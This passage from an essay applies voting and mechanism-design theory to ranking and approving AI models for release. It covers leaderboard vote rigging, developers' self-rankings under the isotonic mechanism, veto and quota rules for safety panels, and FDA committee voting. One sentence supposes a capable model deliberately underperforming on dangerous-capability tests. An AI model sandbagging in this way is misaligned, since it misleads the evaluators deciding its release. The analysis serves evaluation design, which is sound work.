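Without such agreement, majority preferences can form a cycle. If one evaluator ranks three models X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whoever decides the order of the comparisons can then influence the result even if everyone votes sincerely. *Voting Methods* gives an example in which Z wins although all three voters prefer X to Z. The moderator first holds a vote between W and X, which W wins. Y then beats W, and Z beats Y.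 A developer that compared candidate models in a knockout like this could influence the result in the same way, so evaluators should compare every pair and see all the results.

### Developers who rank their competitors

Suppose four developers, P, Q, R and S, each rank the other three developers' models, again with 2, 1 and 0 points. Their sincere rankings are:

- P ranks Q, R, S.
- Q ranks P, R, S.
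- R ranks P, Q, S.
- S ranks Q, R, P.

Suppose four developers each rank the other three's models, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Q gets 5 points, P gets 4, R gets 3 and S gets 0. If P reverses its ranking from Q, R, S to S, R, Q, then Q drops to 3 points, R stays at 3 and S rises to 2. P still has 4 points, which now puts it first. So forbidding developers to rank their own models doesn't stop them from improving their own position.

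*Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) found that people review each other less fairly when they compete. In the experiment, participants made pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. In the competitive version, artists whose work appeared in the same exhibition had to share the reward, so keeping out a competitor's picture left more for the others. Competition made the pictures more varied, but it reduced agreement between reviewers. Competitive reviewers rejected more pictures without raising the average quality of those exhibited, because they also rejected more good ones.

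The researchers checked quality against 23,627 ratings by people outside the experiment. Companies that rank one another's models would have to support a harsh ranking with test results, which the players didn't have to do.

Theorists call a rule impartial if no participant's report can affect that participant's own place. One way to achieve this is to divide the participants into groups that judge only each other:

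1. Before anyone reports, the organiser draws lots to divide the developers into two groups. Suppose P and S are in one group, and Q and R are in the other.
2. P and S rank only the models from Q and R, while Q and R rank only those from P and S.
3. The organiser combines the reports to put the models in order within each group. With the sincere rankings above, P comes before S, and Q comes before R.
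4. The organiser has also drawn lots for the places in the final ranking. One group gets first and third place, and the other gets second and fourth.

P can now influence only the order of Q and R. Its own place depends on the reports from Q and R and on the lots, so it can't gain a higher place by lying about Q.

This can make the final ranking less accurate. If the group with Q and R gets first and third place, the ranking is Q, P, R, S, the same as under the sincere Borda count. If the draw gives those places to the other group, the ranking is P, Q, S, R, which puts S above R although P and Q both ranked R higher. The method can't correct this because nobody compares models from different groups.

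Splitting developers into two groups that judge each other's models also wastes expertise. With four developers, each model gets two reports instead of three, and with six it gets three instead of five. The developer that knows most about a model's weaknesses may be in the same group and so unable to judge it. That developer could still give test logs to the other group to check, as long as it didn't take part in the ranking.

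Some drawback like this is unavoidable. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin studied rules for awarding a prize when each participant nominates one of the others. They proved in 2013 that no impartial rule without an element of chance can guarantee both that someone nominated by everyone else wins and that someone nominated by nobody loses.

Impartiality also fails to remove some motives for misreporting. If Q's launch threatens P's sales, P may rank Q last even though P's own place won't change. P and Q could also agree to rank each other favourably, which is easier if they are in different groups. A company that only needs to know whether each model is acceptable can judge every model against a fixed standard instead of ranking them. P's report on Q then has no effect on whether P's own model passes, though P may still want Q to fail.

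### Votes on public leaderboards

The best-known rankings of AI models come from public votes. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Users mostly vote for the answer they like rather than the safer model, but a safety leaderboard could work the same way. A high rank is valuable because investors direct money towards models that score well, as Dave and colleagues describe.

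The usual method for turning such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a score and assumes that a model with score a beats one with score b with probability

e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model that leads by one point has a 73% chance. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A vote between models Y and Z changes their scores, which changes how much model X gains from having beaten either of them. A voter who wants to promote X can therefore have a reason to vote falsely even when X isn't one of the two models shown.

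*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated that any one model appeared in about 1% of comparisons when the site had more than 190 models, so voters who helped a model only when it appeared would waste most of their time. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, casting false votes on other pairs as well could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes.

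Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, connect this weakness to the Borda count, because earlier work had shown that the Bradley–Terry model in effect ranks options the same way. They tested several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised some models by as many as 20 places and could raise 23 of the 55 by more than 10. A gain of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move.

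Voters could also promote a model without casting a false vote, by asking only the kinds of question that it answers well. Choosing a language that suited the model raised some models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 votes could have an effect. Each vote is sincere, so this isn't strategic misreporting, but it distorts the ranking much as publishing only favourable test results does. Combined with adding copies of other models to the leaderboard, it raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten.

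These figures describe what interested voters could do, based on stored votes rather than a live site. The figures for false voting also assume that voters can identify the anonymous models. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000, but some of its specialised leaderboards are about as small as the set the researchers tested.

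A site can protect its rankings by verifying voters' identities, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and giving each type of question equal weight. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to wins by strong models. They took the idea from the Pacific island state of Nauru, where a first-place vote is worth 1 point, a second-place vote ½ and a third-place vote ⅓. Under Nauru's rule, X would win the first Borda example by 4 points to 3.5 if everyone were sincere, and would still win by 3.67 to 3.5 if the two evaluators who prefer Y put X last.

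On the leaderboard data, a version of this weighting reduced the largest gain from adding copies of models (from 15 places to 8) but slightly raised the average gain (from 2.74 to 2.81). Evidence from elections is also mildly encouraging. Studies have documented effective strategic voting and nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, but the same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no choice of points can remove the incentive completely.

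## Asking developers to rank their own models

Rules that stop a developer from influencing how its own models are ranked also discard what it knows about them. Its staff train the models, run the internal tests and read users' complaints, whereas SecureBio had only four working days with Astra. An organiser could still use that knowledge by asking the developer to rank its models against each other, because the developer can't put them all first.

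*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), by Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a way to combine an owner's ranking with outsiders' scores. Su intended it for researchers who submit several papers to the same conference, and trials so far have tested it on papers rather than on the safety of AI models.

### The isotonic mechanism

Su named the method after isotonic regression, a standard way of fitting numbers to a known order. For a developer with several models, it would work like this:

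1. The developer ranks its models from safest to least safe, before it sees any outside scores.
2. Outside evaluators score each model, with some error.
3. The organiser publishes the scores that are closest to the evaluators' scores without contradicting the developer's order.

If y₁ to yₙ are the evaluators' scores and r₁ to rₙ the published ones, "closest" means that the published scores make this sum as small as possible:

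(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)².

If the evaluators' scores agree with the developer's ranking, the organiser publishes them unchanged. Otherwise, the organiser averages the scores of models that are next to each other in the ranking but whose scores are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no conflict remains. Suppose evaluators give four models 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the developer ranks the third model above the second. The organiser replaces the 7 and the 4 with 5.5 each and publishes 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Averaging never changes the total, which here stays at 22.

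Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that an owner can't do better on average than to report the true order of their items if three conditions hold. The owner must know that order. The evaluators' errors must follow the same pattern for every item, though they may share a bias, such as a general tendency to be harsh. The owner's benefit must be a convex function of each published score, added up over all the items, which means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Su thinks this last condition is plausible at conferences, where a slightly higher score may earn a paper a talk instead of a poster, but a very high one may win an award that makes its authors well known.

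A false ranking conflicts with the scores more often than a true one, so it leads to more averaging. Averaging moves points from high scores to low ones, which hurts a developer whose benefit is convex in the score. Suppose model X deserves an 8 and model Y a 6, and each outside score is equally likely to be two points too high or too low. The developer's benefit from each model is the square of its published score.

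| Evaluators' scores for X and Y | Published if X is first | Benefit | Published if Y is first | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 | 164 | 9 and 9 | 162 |
| 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 116 | 7 and 7 | 98 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 and 7 | 98 | 6 and 8 | 100 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 52 | 5 and 5 | 50 |
| Average | | 107.5 | | 102.5 |

The false ranking works better for the developer in the third row, where the evaluators happen to prefer Y. But the developer has to rank the models before it knows which row applies, and the honest ranking works better on average. The honest ranking also makes the scores more accurate. The squared errors for the two models add up to 8 in every row before the adjustment, and to 6.5 on average after it.

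Su also proves that only questions about comparisons can guarantee honesty for every convex benefit. Asking whether a model deserves at least a 7 gives no such guarantee, and no useful question can guarantee honesty from an owner with a single item. Some comparisons fail too. If the organiser proposes a complete order and asks whether it is right, an owner who knows it is can sometimes gain by saying no. Coarse rankings do work if the organiser fixes the group sizes in advance, so a developer unsure of the full order of its six models could instead name the safest two.

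### The ICML experiment

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried the method on papers submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences. The conference received 6,538 papers from 18,535 authors that year. Just after the deadline, the researchers asked authors with more than one paper to rank their own, and told them the rankings would not affect any decision. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. Only 30.4% of all authors completed the survey, and those with many papers were less likely to supply a ranking.

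Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers picked one reviewer's score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the authors' rankings and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. The true proportional improvement is probably larger, because the scores used for comparison were also noisy.

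Some of this improvement may have come from averaging rather than the authors' knowledge. In the table above, even the false ranking reduces the total squared error from 8 to 7.5. A more direct sign of the authors' knowledge is that the papers they ranked highest averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale, slightly more than the 4.50 for those they ranked lowest. For 42.2% of the authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one.

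Authors may still have seen merits that reviewers missed. A follow-up study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), counted citations over 16 months. According to Su and Su's summary in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest, and authors had ranked 17 of the 22 most cited papers first.

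Since the rankings had no consequences, the experiment shows what authors know when they have little reason to lie. In the survey, only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it had consequences, and people may not predict their own behaviour well.

Several researchers raised this problem in comments on the experiment. An author might favour their first-author papers, or rank a graduating student's paper higher to help the student find a job. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) points out that big conferences take place every year, so authors could try different ranking strategies and learn which ones work. It proposes asking reviewers for rankings instead. Others worried that authors would submit low-effort papers just to change the ranking, since a longer list lets the method correct more errors.

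Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, accept that real authors may want things the theory leaves out. They add that the method could fail even where the theorem holds, if authors don't understand why honesty is in their interest. They advise starting with uses where little depends on the ranking, and watching how authors respond.

After further surveys in 2024 and 2025, ICML began officially using self-rankings in 2026 to find papers that need more attention. If a paper's adjusted score is far from its original score, the conference alerts the area chair, the researcher who oversees its reviews. The area chair can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The alert doesn't show whether the authors thought more or less of the paper than the reviewers did, which makes it harder for authors to predict what they would gain from a false ranking.

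Su's theorem doesn't cover this use, because it assumes that authors care about the adjusted scores, whereas here they care about the alerts. An author might want a second look at a badly reviewed paper regardless of its true rank. ICML also combines co-authors' rankings by averaging the scores that each ranking produces. This was the most accurate of the three methods in the 2023 experiment. The other two preserve the incentive to be honest under certain conditions, but averaging doesn't generally do so. A randomised experiment at the 2026 conference is measuring the effect of the length of authors' rankings, and Su and colleagues expected to report findings later that year.

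### Duplicate models on leaderboards

Self-rankings may also discourage developers from entering several near-identical copies of a model on a public leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this tactic on sites such as Arena, where scores are close together and depend partly on luck. At the time of the study, the top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place.

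Each copy of a model that a developer enters collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, the chance that one of its copies comes first is 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%. Singh and colleagues (2025) entered identical copies on Arena, and one finished several places above another.

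Hays and colleagues estimated the possible gains by treating Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and simulating new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. Gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as the one for coding, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, and among models with many close competitors. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

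Hays and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call You-Rank-We-Rank:

1. Each developer ranks all the models it enters, including any copies.
2. The site calculates a score for every model from users' votes, with the usual Bradley–Terry method.
3. The site lowers each model's score to the lowest score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it.

If four models score 8, 7, 4 and 3 and their developer ranks the third above the second, this rule changes the scores to 8, 4, 4 and 3. By comparison, the isotonic mechanism changes them to 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

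You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't require the site to identify copies. A developer with two copies must choose in advance which to rank first, and the other can never finish with a higher score. Suppose each copy is equally likely to score high or low, independently of the other. Under the ordinary rule, at least one scores high 75% of the time. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, only the copy ranked first can help the developer, and it scores high 50% of the time, the same as a single entry.

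The protection is approximate. Hays and colleagues bound a developer's gain from copies at the order of 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models. A gain of 1 means winning every leaderboard the developer cares about. Four times as many votes would halve the bound, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate the maximum gain with, for example, 30 votes per pair. The full theorem also requires a large number of models. An extra copy adds votes comparing it with the existing models, which shifts their scores slightly, and this shift matters less when there are many of them.

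In the simulations, adding copies of a model barely raised its rank on average under the new rule, though a few models still rose by about two places. The new rule's rankings were closer to the true order than those from Arena's method on all six leaderboards, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage remained when developers made moderate mistakes in their rankings but disappeared when the mistakes were very large. The simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the results may be less clear-cut with real voters.

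The bound limits the gain from copies, but it doesn't ensure that developers rank their distinct models honestly. Hays and colleagues describe a developer with two models of similar quality. The slightly better one is closed, and the other is open-weight, so anyone can download it. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open one might win the leaderboard for open models. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also pull the open one down. The developer therefore does better to rank the open model first.

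One remedy is to apply the rule separately within each leaderboard, so that a closed model can't affect the ranking of open ones. Hays and colleagues prove that honest ranking is then the best policy for a developer that enters one copy of each model, however few votes there are. The drawback is that two models may appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards. Hays and colleagues also suggest ignoring a developer's ranking of two models once there are enough votes to tell them apart confidently.

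On a live site, a developer could still enter copies of the same model one after another, see how each one scores, and rank every new copy first until one scores well by luck.

### A release line

Both methods work differently when a model needs a minimum score to be released. Suppose the minimum is 7.5, and evaluators give a developer's models X and Y scores of 10 and 6.

| Developer's ranking and method | X | Y | Models that pass |
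|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, either method | 10 | 6 | X |
| False, isotonic mechanism | 8 | 8 | X and Y |
| False, lowest-score rule | 6 | 6 | Neither |

Under the isotonic mechanism, the developer can use X's spare points to lift Y over the release line. Su's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if the developer's benefit is convex, and a release line makes the benefit a step function. Raising a model's score from 7 to 8 gets it released, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds nothing. With a convex benefit, two scores of 8 could never be worth more than a 10 and a 6, but here they produce two releases instead of one.

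The developer takes a risk, since it must rank the models before seeing the scores. If Y gets a 4, the false ranking gives both models a 7, which keeps X from being released. But a developer with good internal tests may be able to predict the scores well enough to know whether the lie is worth trying. Several commentators on the ICML experiment foresaw the same tactic at conferences, where an author could rank a strong paper below a borderline one to help the borderline one get accepted.

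*Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a more gradual version of this step in data from ICLR, another large AI conference. A paper's chance of acceptance rose steeply between average scores of about 4.5 and 6.5, then flattened from about 7. Its chance of a best paper award rose at an increasing rate up to the highest scores, which fits the convexity condition.

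They also prove that convexity isn't necessary if each author may nominate only one paper and cares only about the highest adjusted score. The author's benefit then only has to never fall as that score rises, which is true of a step function. So a safety panel with a release line could let a developer rank several models but release only one. This would remove the reward for lifting Y alongside X, provided the developer doesn't mind which of the two it releases.

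The lowest-score rule is safer in one respect, because it never gives a model a higher score than the evaluators did, so no ranking can make a failing model pass. But it can block a model that deserves to pass. If the developer honestly ranks X first and the evaluators give X a 7 and Y an 8, both get a 7 and neither passes.

A developer that values both releases equally still does best by ranking them honestly under this rule. Suppose X has an 80% chance of reaching the line in the evaluators' scores and Y independently has a 60% chance. The model ranked first passes if its own score reaches the line, but the model ranked second passes only if both scores do, which has a 48% chance. Ranking X first therefore gives an average of 0.80 + 0.48 = 1.28 releases, and ranking Y first gives 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08. But if releasing Y is worth four times as much as releasing X, the developer does better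 by falsely ranking Y first, which is worth 4 × 0.60 + 0.48 = 2.88, compared with 0.80 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.72 for the honest ranking.

### What a safety use would need

A developer may well value the less safe model more, because the model that can do the most damage may also be the one customers will pay the most for. This undermines the isotonic mechanism even without a release line. Su shows that owners still do best by ranking honestly if they care more about points for their better items, but here the better items are the safer models, and the developer may care more about points for the less safe ones. If a point for Y is worth three times as much to the developer as a point for X, the honest ranking in the example is worth 10 + 3 × 6 = 28, and the false one is worth 8 + 3 × 8 = 32. A panel would need some idea of which model the developer most wants to release before it trusted the ranking.

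The panel would also need evidence that developers can rank their own models correctly by risk. Knowing which of one's papers is best isn't much like knowing which of one's models is more likely to help someone build a weapon. The panel could check this at little expense by collecting rankings before outside tests begin, withholding them from the testers, and comparing them with the test results over several releases.

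Su's proof also requires the evaluators' errors to be similar for each model. It no longer applies if a more capable model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities and a weaker one doesn't, because the errors then favour the more capable model.

The mechanism also needs at least two models, but a company often seeks to release one at a time. The company could rank the new model against its older ones, but it would already know the older models' scores, whereas owners in Su's mechanism rank everything before they see any scores. Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang similarly suggested that academic journals could ask authors to compare a new paper with their earlier work. In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues say that designing a truthful method for that situation is an open problem.

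For now, a safety panel would do better to use rankings as ICML does than to adjust scores with them. Adjusting scores by averaging can raise the published score of a dangerous model, even if the developer has made an honest mistake. The panel could leave the scores alone and run more tests when they disagree with the developer's ranking. It should forbid ties or fix the size of the groups, because authors at ICML can avoid any discrepancy by declaring all their papers equally good.

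If a panel later wanted rankings to influence releases, it would first need to learn how developers rank their models when the rankings have consequences. Su and colleagues recommend a randomised trial for conferences in which only some authors' rankings affect decisions. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a similar trial with developers would yield far fewer rankings than the 1,342 from ICML.

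## Threshold approvals: yes-or-no votes and quotas

A developer that ranks its own models may be able to use one model's score to lift another above the threshold for release. This tactic isn't possible when outside evaluators judge one model at a time and say only whether it is on the safe side of the threshold. The model is then approved if the number of evaluators who say it is safe meets a quota. Anthropic has asked its own staff a similar yes-or-no question about a capability threshold.

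### Two outcomes and a quota

Suppose the company releases a model if at least k evaluators approve it, and one evaluator simply prefers release. If at least k others approve, the company releases the model whatever this evaluator does. If k − 2 or fewer others approve, it holds the model back regardless. The evaluator's vote matters only when exactly k − 1 others approve, and then approving brings about the release this evaluator wants. The same reasoning works for someone who prefers a hold, so any fixed quota is strategyproof for people who simply prefer one of two outcomes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two options.

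In the running example, three of the five evaluators, a majority, approve at a line of 6.5. A majority vote always gives the same verdict as comparing the median score with the line, because the median of five scores reaches the line exactly when at least three of the scores do. Under a quota of four, the second-lowest score must reach the line, and under unanimity, the lowest must. Those scores are 6 and 5, so the company would hold the model back under either rule.

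Voting prevents A from dragging down a mean with a 0, since "no" is the most negative answer available. But the company learns less from votes than from scores. A three-to-two vote could mean that three evaluators think the model barely reaches the line and two think it deserves a 0, or that all five place it within half a point of the line.

The quota determines how many captured evaluators it takes to control the verdict, as phantom votes do for a median. With a quota of four on a panel of five, it takes four captured evaluators to force a release and two to block it. If approval must be unanimous, one can block it. A company should therefore set a high quota if it worries that auditors will vote yes to win their next contract, and a lower one if it worries that competitors will vote no to delay the release.

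The proof assumes that evaluators care only about the verdict. An auditor who hopes for another invitation also cares how their vote looks. If A expects at least three colleagues to approve, voting no won't stop the release but may annoy the developer, so A is better off approving. If A and B approve for this reason, and so does C despite finding something worrying, the model can pass even though most of the panel thinks it is unsafe.

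### Vetoes when evaluators hold different evidence

Even evaluators who all want the right verdict can have a reason to vote against their own evidence. The proof above does not apply to them, because the outcome each one prefers depends on what the others know.

The Condorcet jury theorem, the classic argument for majority votes, holds that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, five independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) points out that most proofs of the theorem assume that people vote sincerely. It shows that it may not be rational for everyone to do so, even when everyone wants the group to choose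 the better option.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone tests it. Each evaluator runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time, and they vote without comparing results. Each reassuring result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each warning divides them by 4.

Suppose that release requires every evaluator's approval, and one evaluator's test has produced a warning. This evaluator's vote matters only if everyone else approves. If the others vote according to their tests, their approval means that all their results were reassuring. Assume that the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, and that each reassuring result multiplies the odds of safety by 4 while each warning divides them by 4. On a panel of three, the odds would be 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1, so the model would be 80% likely to be safe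 despite the warning. On a panel of five, the odds would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1, so the model would be 98% likely to be safe. An evaluator who considers it equally bad to release a dangerous model and to hold back a safe one should therefore ignore the warning and approve.

But if all evaluators approved regardless of their test results, their approvals would reveal nothing, and an evaluator with a warning would again have good reason to vote no. In equilibrium, evaluators with a warning therefore approve only some of the time. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) derives this equilibrium for juries that must be unanimous to convict. In its model, applied to this panel of five, evaluators with a reassuring result always approve, and those with a warning approve 56% of the time. The company then releases 11% of dangerous models and holds back 37% of safe ones.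 Under majority rule, where sincere voting is an equilibrium in this example, both error rates are only 6%.

The veto rule also becomes less safe as the panel grows, releasing 8% of dangerous models with three evaluators, 11% with five and 14% with twelve. Unanimous approval from five evaluators would make the model 99.9% likely to be safe if everyone voted according to their test, but in the equilibrium it makes the model only 85% likely to be safe.

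These figures treat the two errors as equally bad. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is far worse will want more certainty before approving, so a higher quota may suit them. For each quota on a panel of five, the table shows how much worse releasing a dangerous model has to be for sincere voting to be an equilibrium, and how often each error occurs if everyone votes sincerely.

| Approvals needed | Releasing a dangerous model is this many times as bad as holding back a safe one | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
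|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ¼ to 4 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4 to 64 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 64 to 1,024 | 0.03% | 67% |

So giving every evaluator a veto makes sense on this panel if they all think a dangerous release is at least 64 times as bad as an unnecessary hold. That view isn't absurd for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If they think a dangerous release is only nine times as bad, the veto rule releases 0.5% of dangerous models and holds back 59% of safe ones, because some evaluators ignore the warnings they receive. A quota of four would release slightly more dangerous models, 0.7%, but hold back only 26% of safe ones.

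Few evaluators will work out an equilibrium before they vote, but many people have assumed that a colleague would have caught any real problem. This assumption is least justified when the colleagues all relied on the same test, because four approvals based on one test provide little more evidence than one approval. It is also a mistake when the colleagues tested for something else, as when only one member of a panel can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Giving each evaluator a veto is therefore easier to defend when they are specialists who cover different hazards than when they are generalists who judge the same evidence.

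### Jury experiments and discussion

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli and her co-authors tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three and six people. Each participant received a private clue and voted on the equivalent of a conviction, which required either a majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own clue indicated innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

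The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. Unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, although the theory predicted more. Under unanimity, one person who sticks to their own clue can prevent a conviction, so a group can produce fewer wrongful convictions than the theory predicts if a few members don't vote strategically. A company that gives every evaluator a veto may also benefit from such people, but it can't tell from a unanimous vote whether the panel included any.

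The theory also assumes that people vote without talking. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) varied whether participants could communicate before voting, whether their interests agreed or conflicted, and whether the group needed a simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, as theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank significantly and decisions improved under every rule. Participants consistently revealed their private information in public messages, and those messages predicted the group's choice well.

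The quota matters less after an honest discussion. If five evaluators with the same aims have pooled their test results, they all calculate the same odds and want the same verdict, so they can reach it under any quota. The evaluator with the warning no longer has to guess what the others found.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues for unanimity partly because jurors can communicate and partly because a divided jury leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. A safety panel could copy the mistrial rule by requiring unanimity to refuse a release as well as to allow one, and ordering more tests when the panel splits. A vote would then also matter when everyone else had voted no, so an evaluator who had seen a warning could no longer assume that the others had seen only reassuring results.

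Discussion helps less if some evaluators have a reason to mislead the others. Under a veto rule, an evaluator who wants the model held back can block it alone, but one who wants it released has to win over the whole panel, and so has a strong reason to keep quiet about a warning. Feddersen remarked in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Goeree and Yariv's participants were fairly open even when their interests conflicted, but they had no employer or future client to think about. Evaluators should write down their test results before the discussion starts, so the panel can see if anyone leaves something out.

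### Sequential and simultaneous votes on new drugs

If evaluators vote one after another, they can see earlier votes instead of having to imagine them. Suppose the first two in the example approve and the third's test gives a warning. The odds are again 4 to 1 that the model is safe, so the third approves as well. The third would have approved with either result, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position. Everyone after the first two approves whatever their tests show, which economists call an information cascade. If the model is dangerous, there is a 4% chance that the first two tests are both wrong, in which case the panel approves it unanimously.

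The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how its advisory committees vote partly because of this theory. These committees of outside experts advise it on whether difficult new drugs and devices are safe and effective enough to approve. Until mid-2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their reasons as they went. Since then, they have voted at the same time and explained their votes afterwards. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the new method as open, simultaneous and visual. Members no longer know how others voted when they cast their own votes, but drug companies and everyone else can still see how each member voted.

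*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the two procedures using transcripts and minutes from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under sequential voting, compared with 26% after the change. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimated that around half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that members did so in 9% of the sequential votes. Temporary members were more likely than standing ones to follow the others, which is a bad sign for AI safety panels because they are mostly temporary.

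The 9% is an estimate from a statistical model of how experts vote, since nobody recorded their private views. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* proposes a different main explanation. After 2007, members could no longer wait to hear the reasons that came with earlier votes, so they had more reason to question one another before voting. The discussions covered a wider range of topics, members directed more of their questions to each other, and they shared speaking time more equally. Once the analysis accounted for the breadth of discussion, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

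The new procedure may also have led to better advice. A smaller proportion of the drugs that committees recommended later left the market over safety or efficacy, or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, even though the committees recommended a slightly higher share of drugs than before. But all the committees changed their procedure at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as different drugs, different experts, or a controversy about members' conflicts of interest around the time of the reform.

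Saab argues in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* that experts on these committees want to conform, which may override their own evidence. They would then follow earlier votes even when they learned nothing from those votes. However, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* finds that on a panel for heart and circulation devices, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. If people followed the votes before theirs, later voters should have been in the majority more often. But the study covers only divided votes, so it leaves out any meeting where everyone followed the earlier votes.

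The seating pattern also appeared in meetings with simultaneous votes, so voting simultaneously may not remove the effects of who speaks first. A safety panel should also draw lots for the speaking order.

Wiedman's *Good Information Cascades* (2014) shows that, in some models, a sequence of votes by experts who differ from one another can yield more information than a simultaneous vote. The effect of simultaneous voting on leniency is unclear. FDAnews' *‘Blind’ PMA Panels More Likely to Give Thumbs Up, Analysis Finds* (2018) reports that FDA device panels seemed more willing to approve devices after they switched to simultaneous voting in 2010, but the FDA changed the question they voted on at the same time.

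The drug committees still favour simultaneous voting for a panel that can talk before it votes. The members can exchange evidence beforehand, so they lose little by not seeing each other's votes as they cast their own. They should give their reasons only after all the votes are in.

### Reports close to the line

Even a panel that votes well relies on measurements from people who know where the release line is. If the line is 6.5, reporting a 6.4 as a 6.5 turns a hold into a release. Reporting a 3 as a 6.5 does the same, but such a large lie is easier to detect and harder to defend. Reporting an 8 as a 9 doesn't change the decision. We should therefore expect most false reports to raise scores from just below the line to at or just above it.

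Scores that have been moved across a threshold are visible in large sets of results. The number of honest scores at each point on a scale usually changes smoothly, so if there are too few just below the threshold and too many just above it, someone has probably moved some of them. Researchers can use this pattern to estimate how many scores are false, but not to identify which ones.

#### Exam grading in New York

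Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used this method on the Regents Examinations, which students in New York State take to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100. Students needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects to earn the standard diploma, and older cohorts could earn a lesser diploma with at least 55. Teachers at the students' own schools marked the exams, which included essays and other open-ended questions. They had to re-mark every maths and science exam that scored between 60 and 64.

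The study covers 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cut-offs and compared it with the actual number of scores near them. They estimate that teachers raised 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, showed no jump at the cut-offs, although a lot depended on those scores too.

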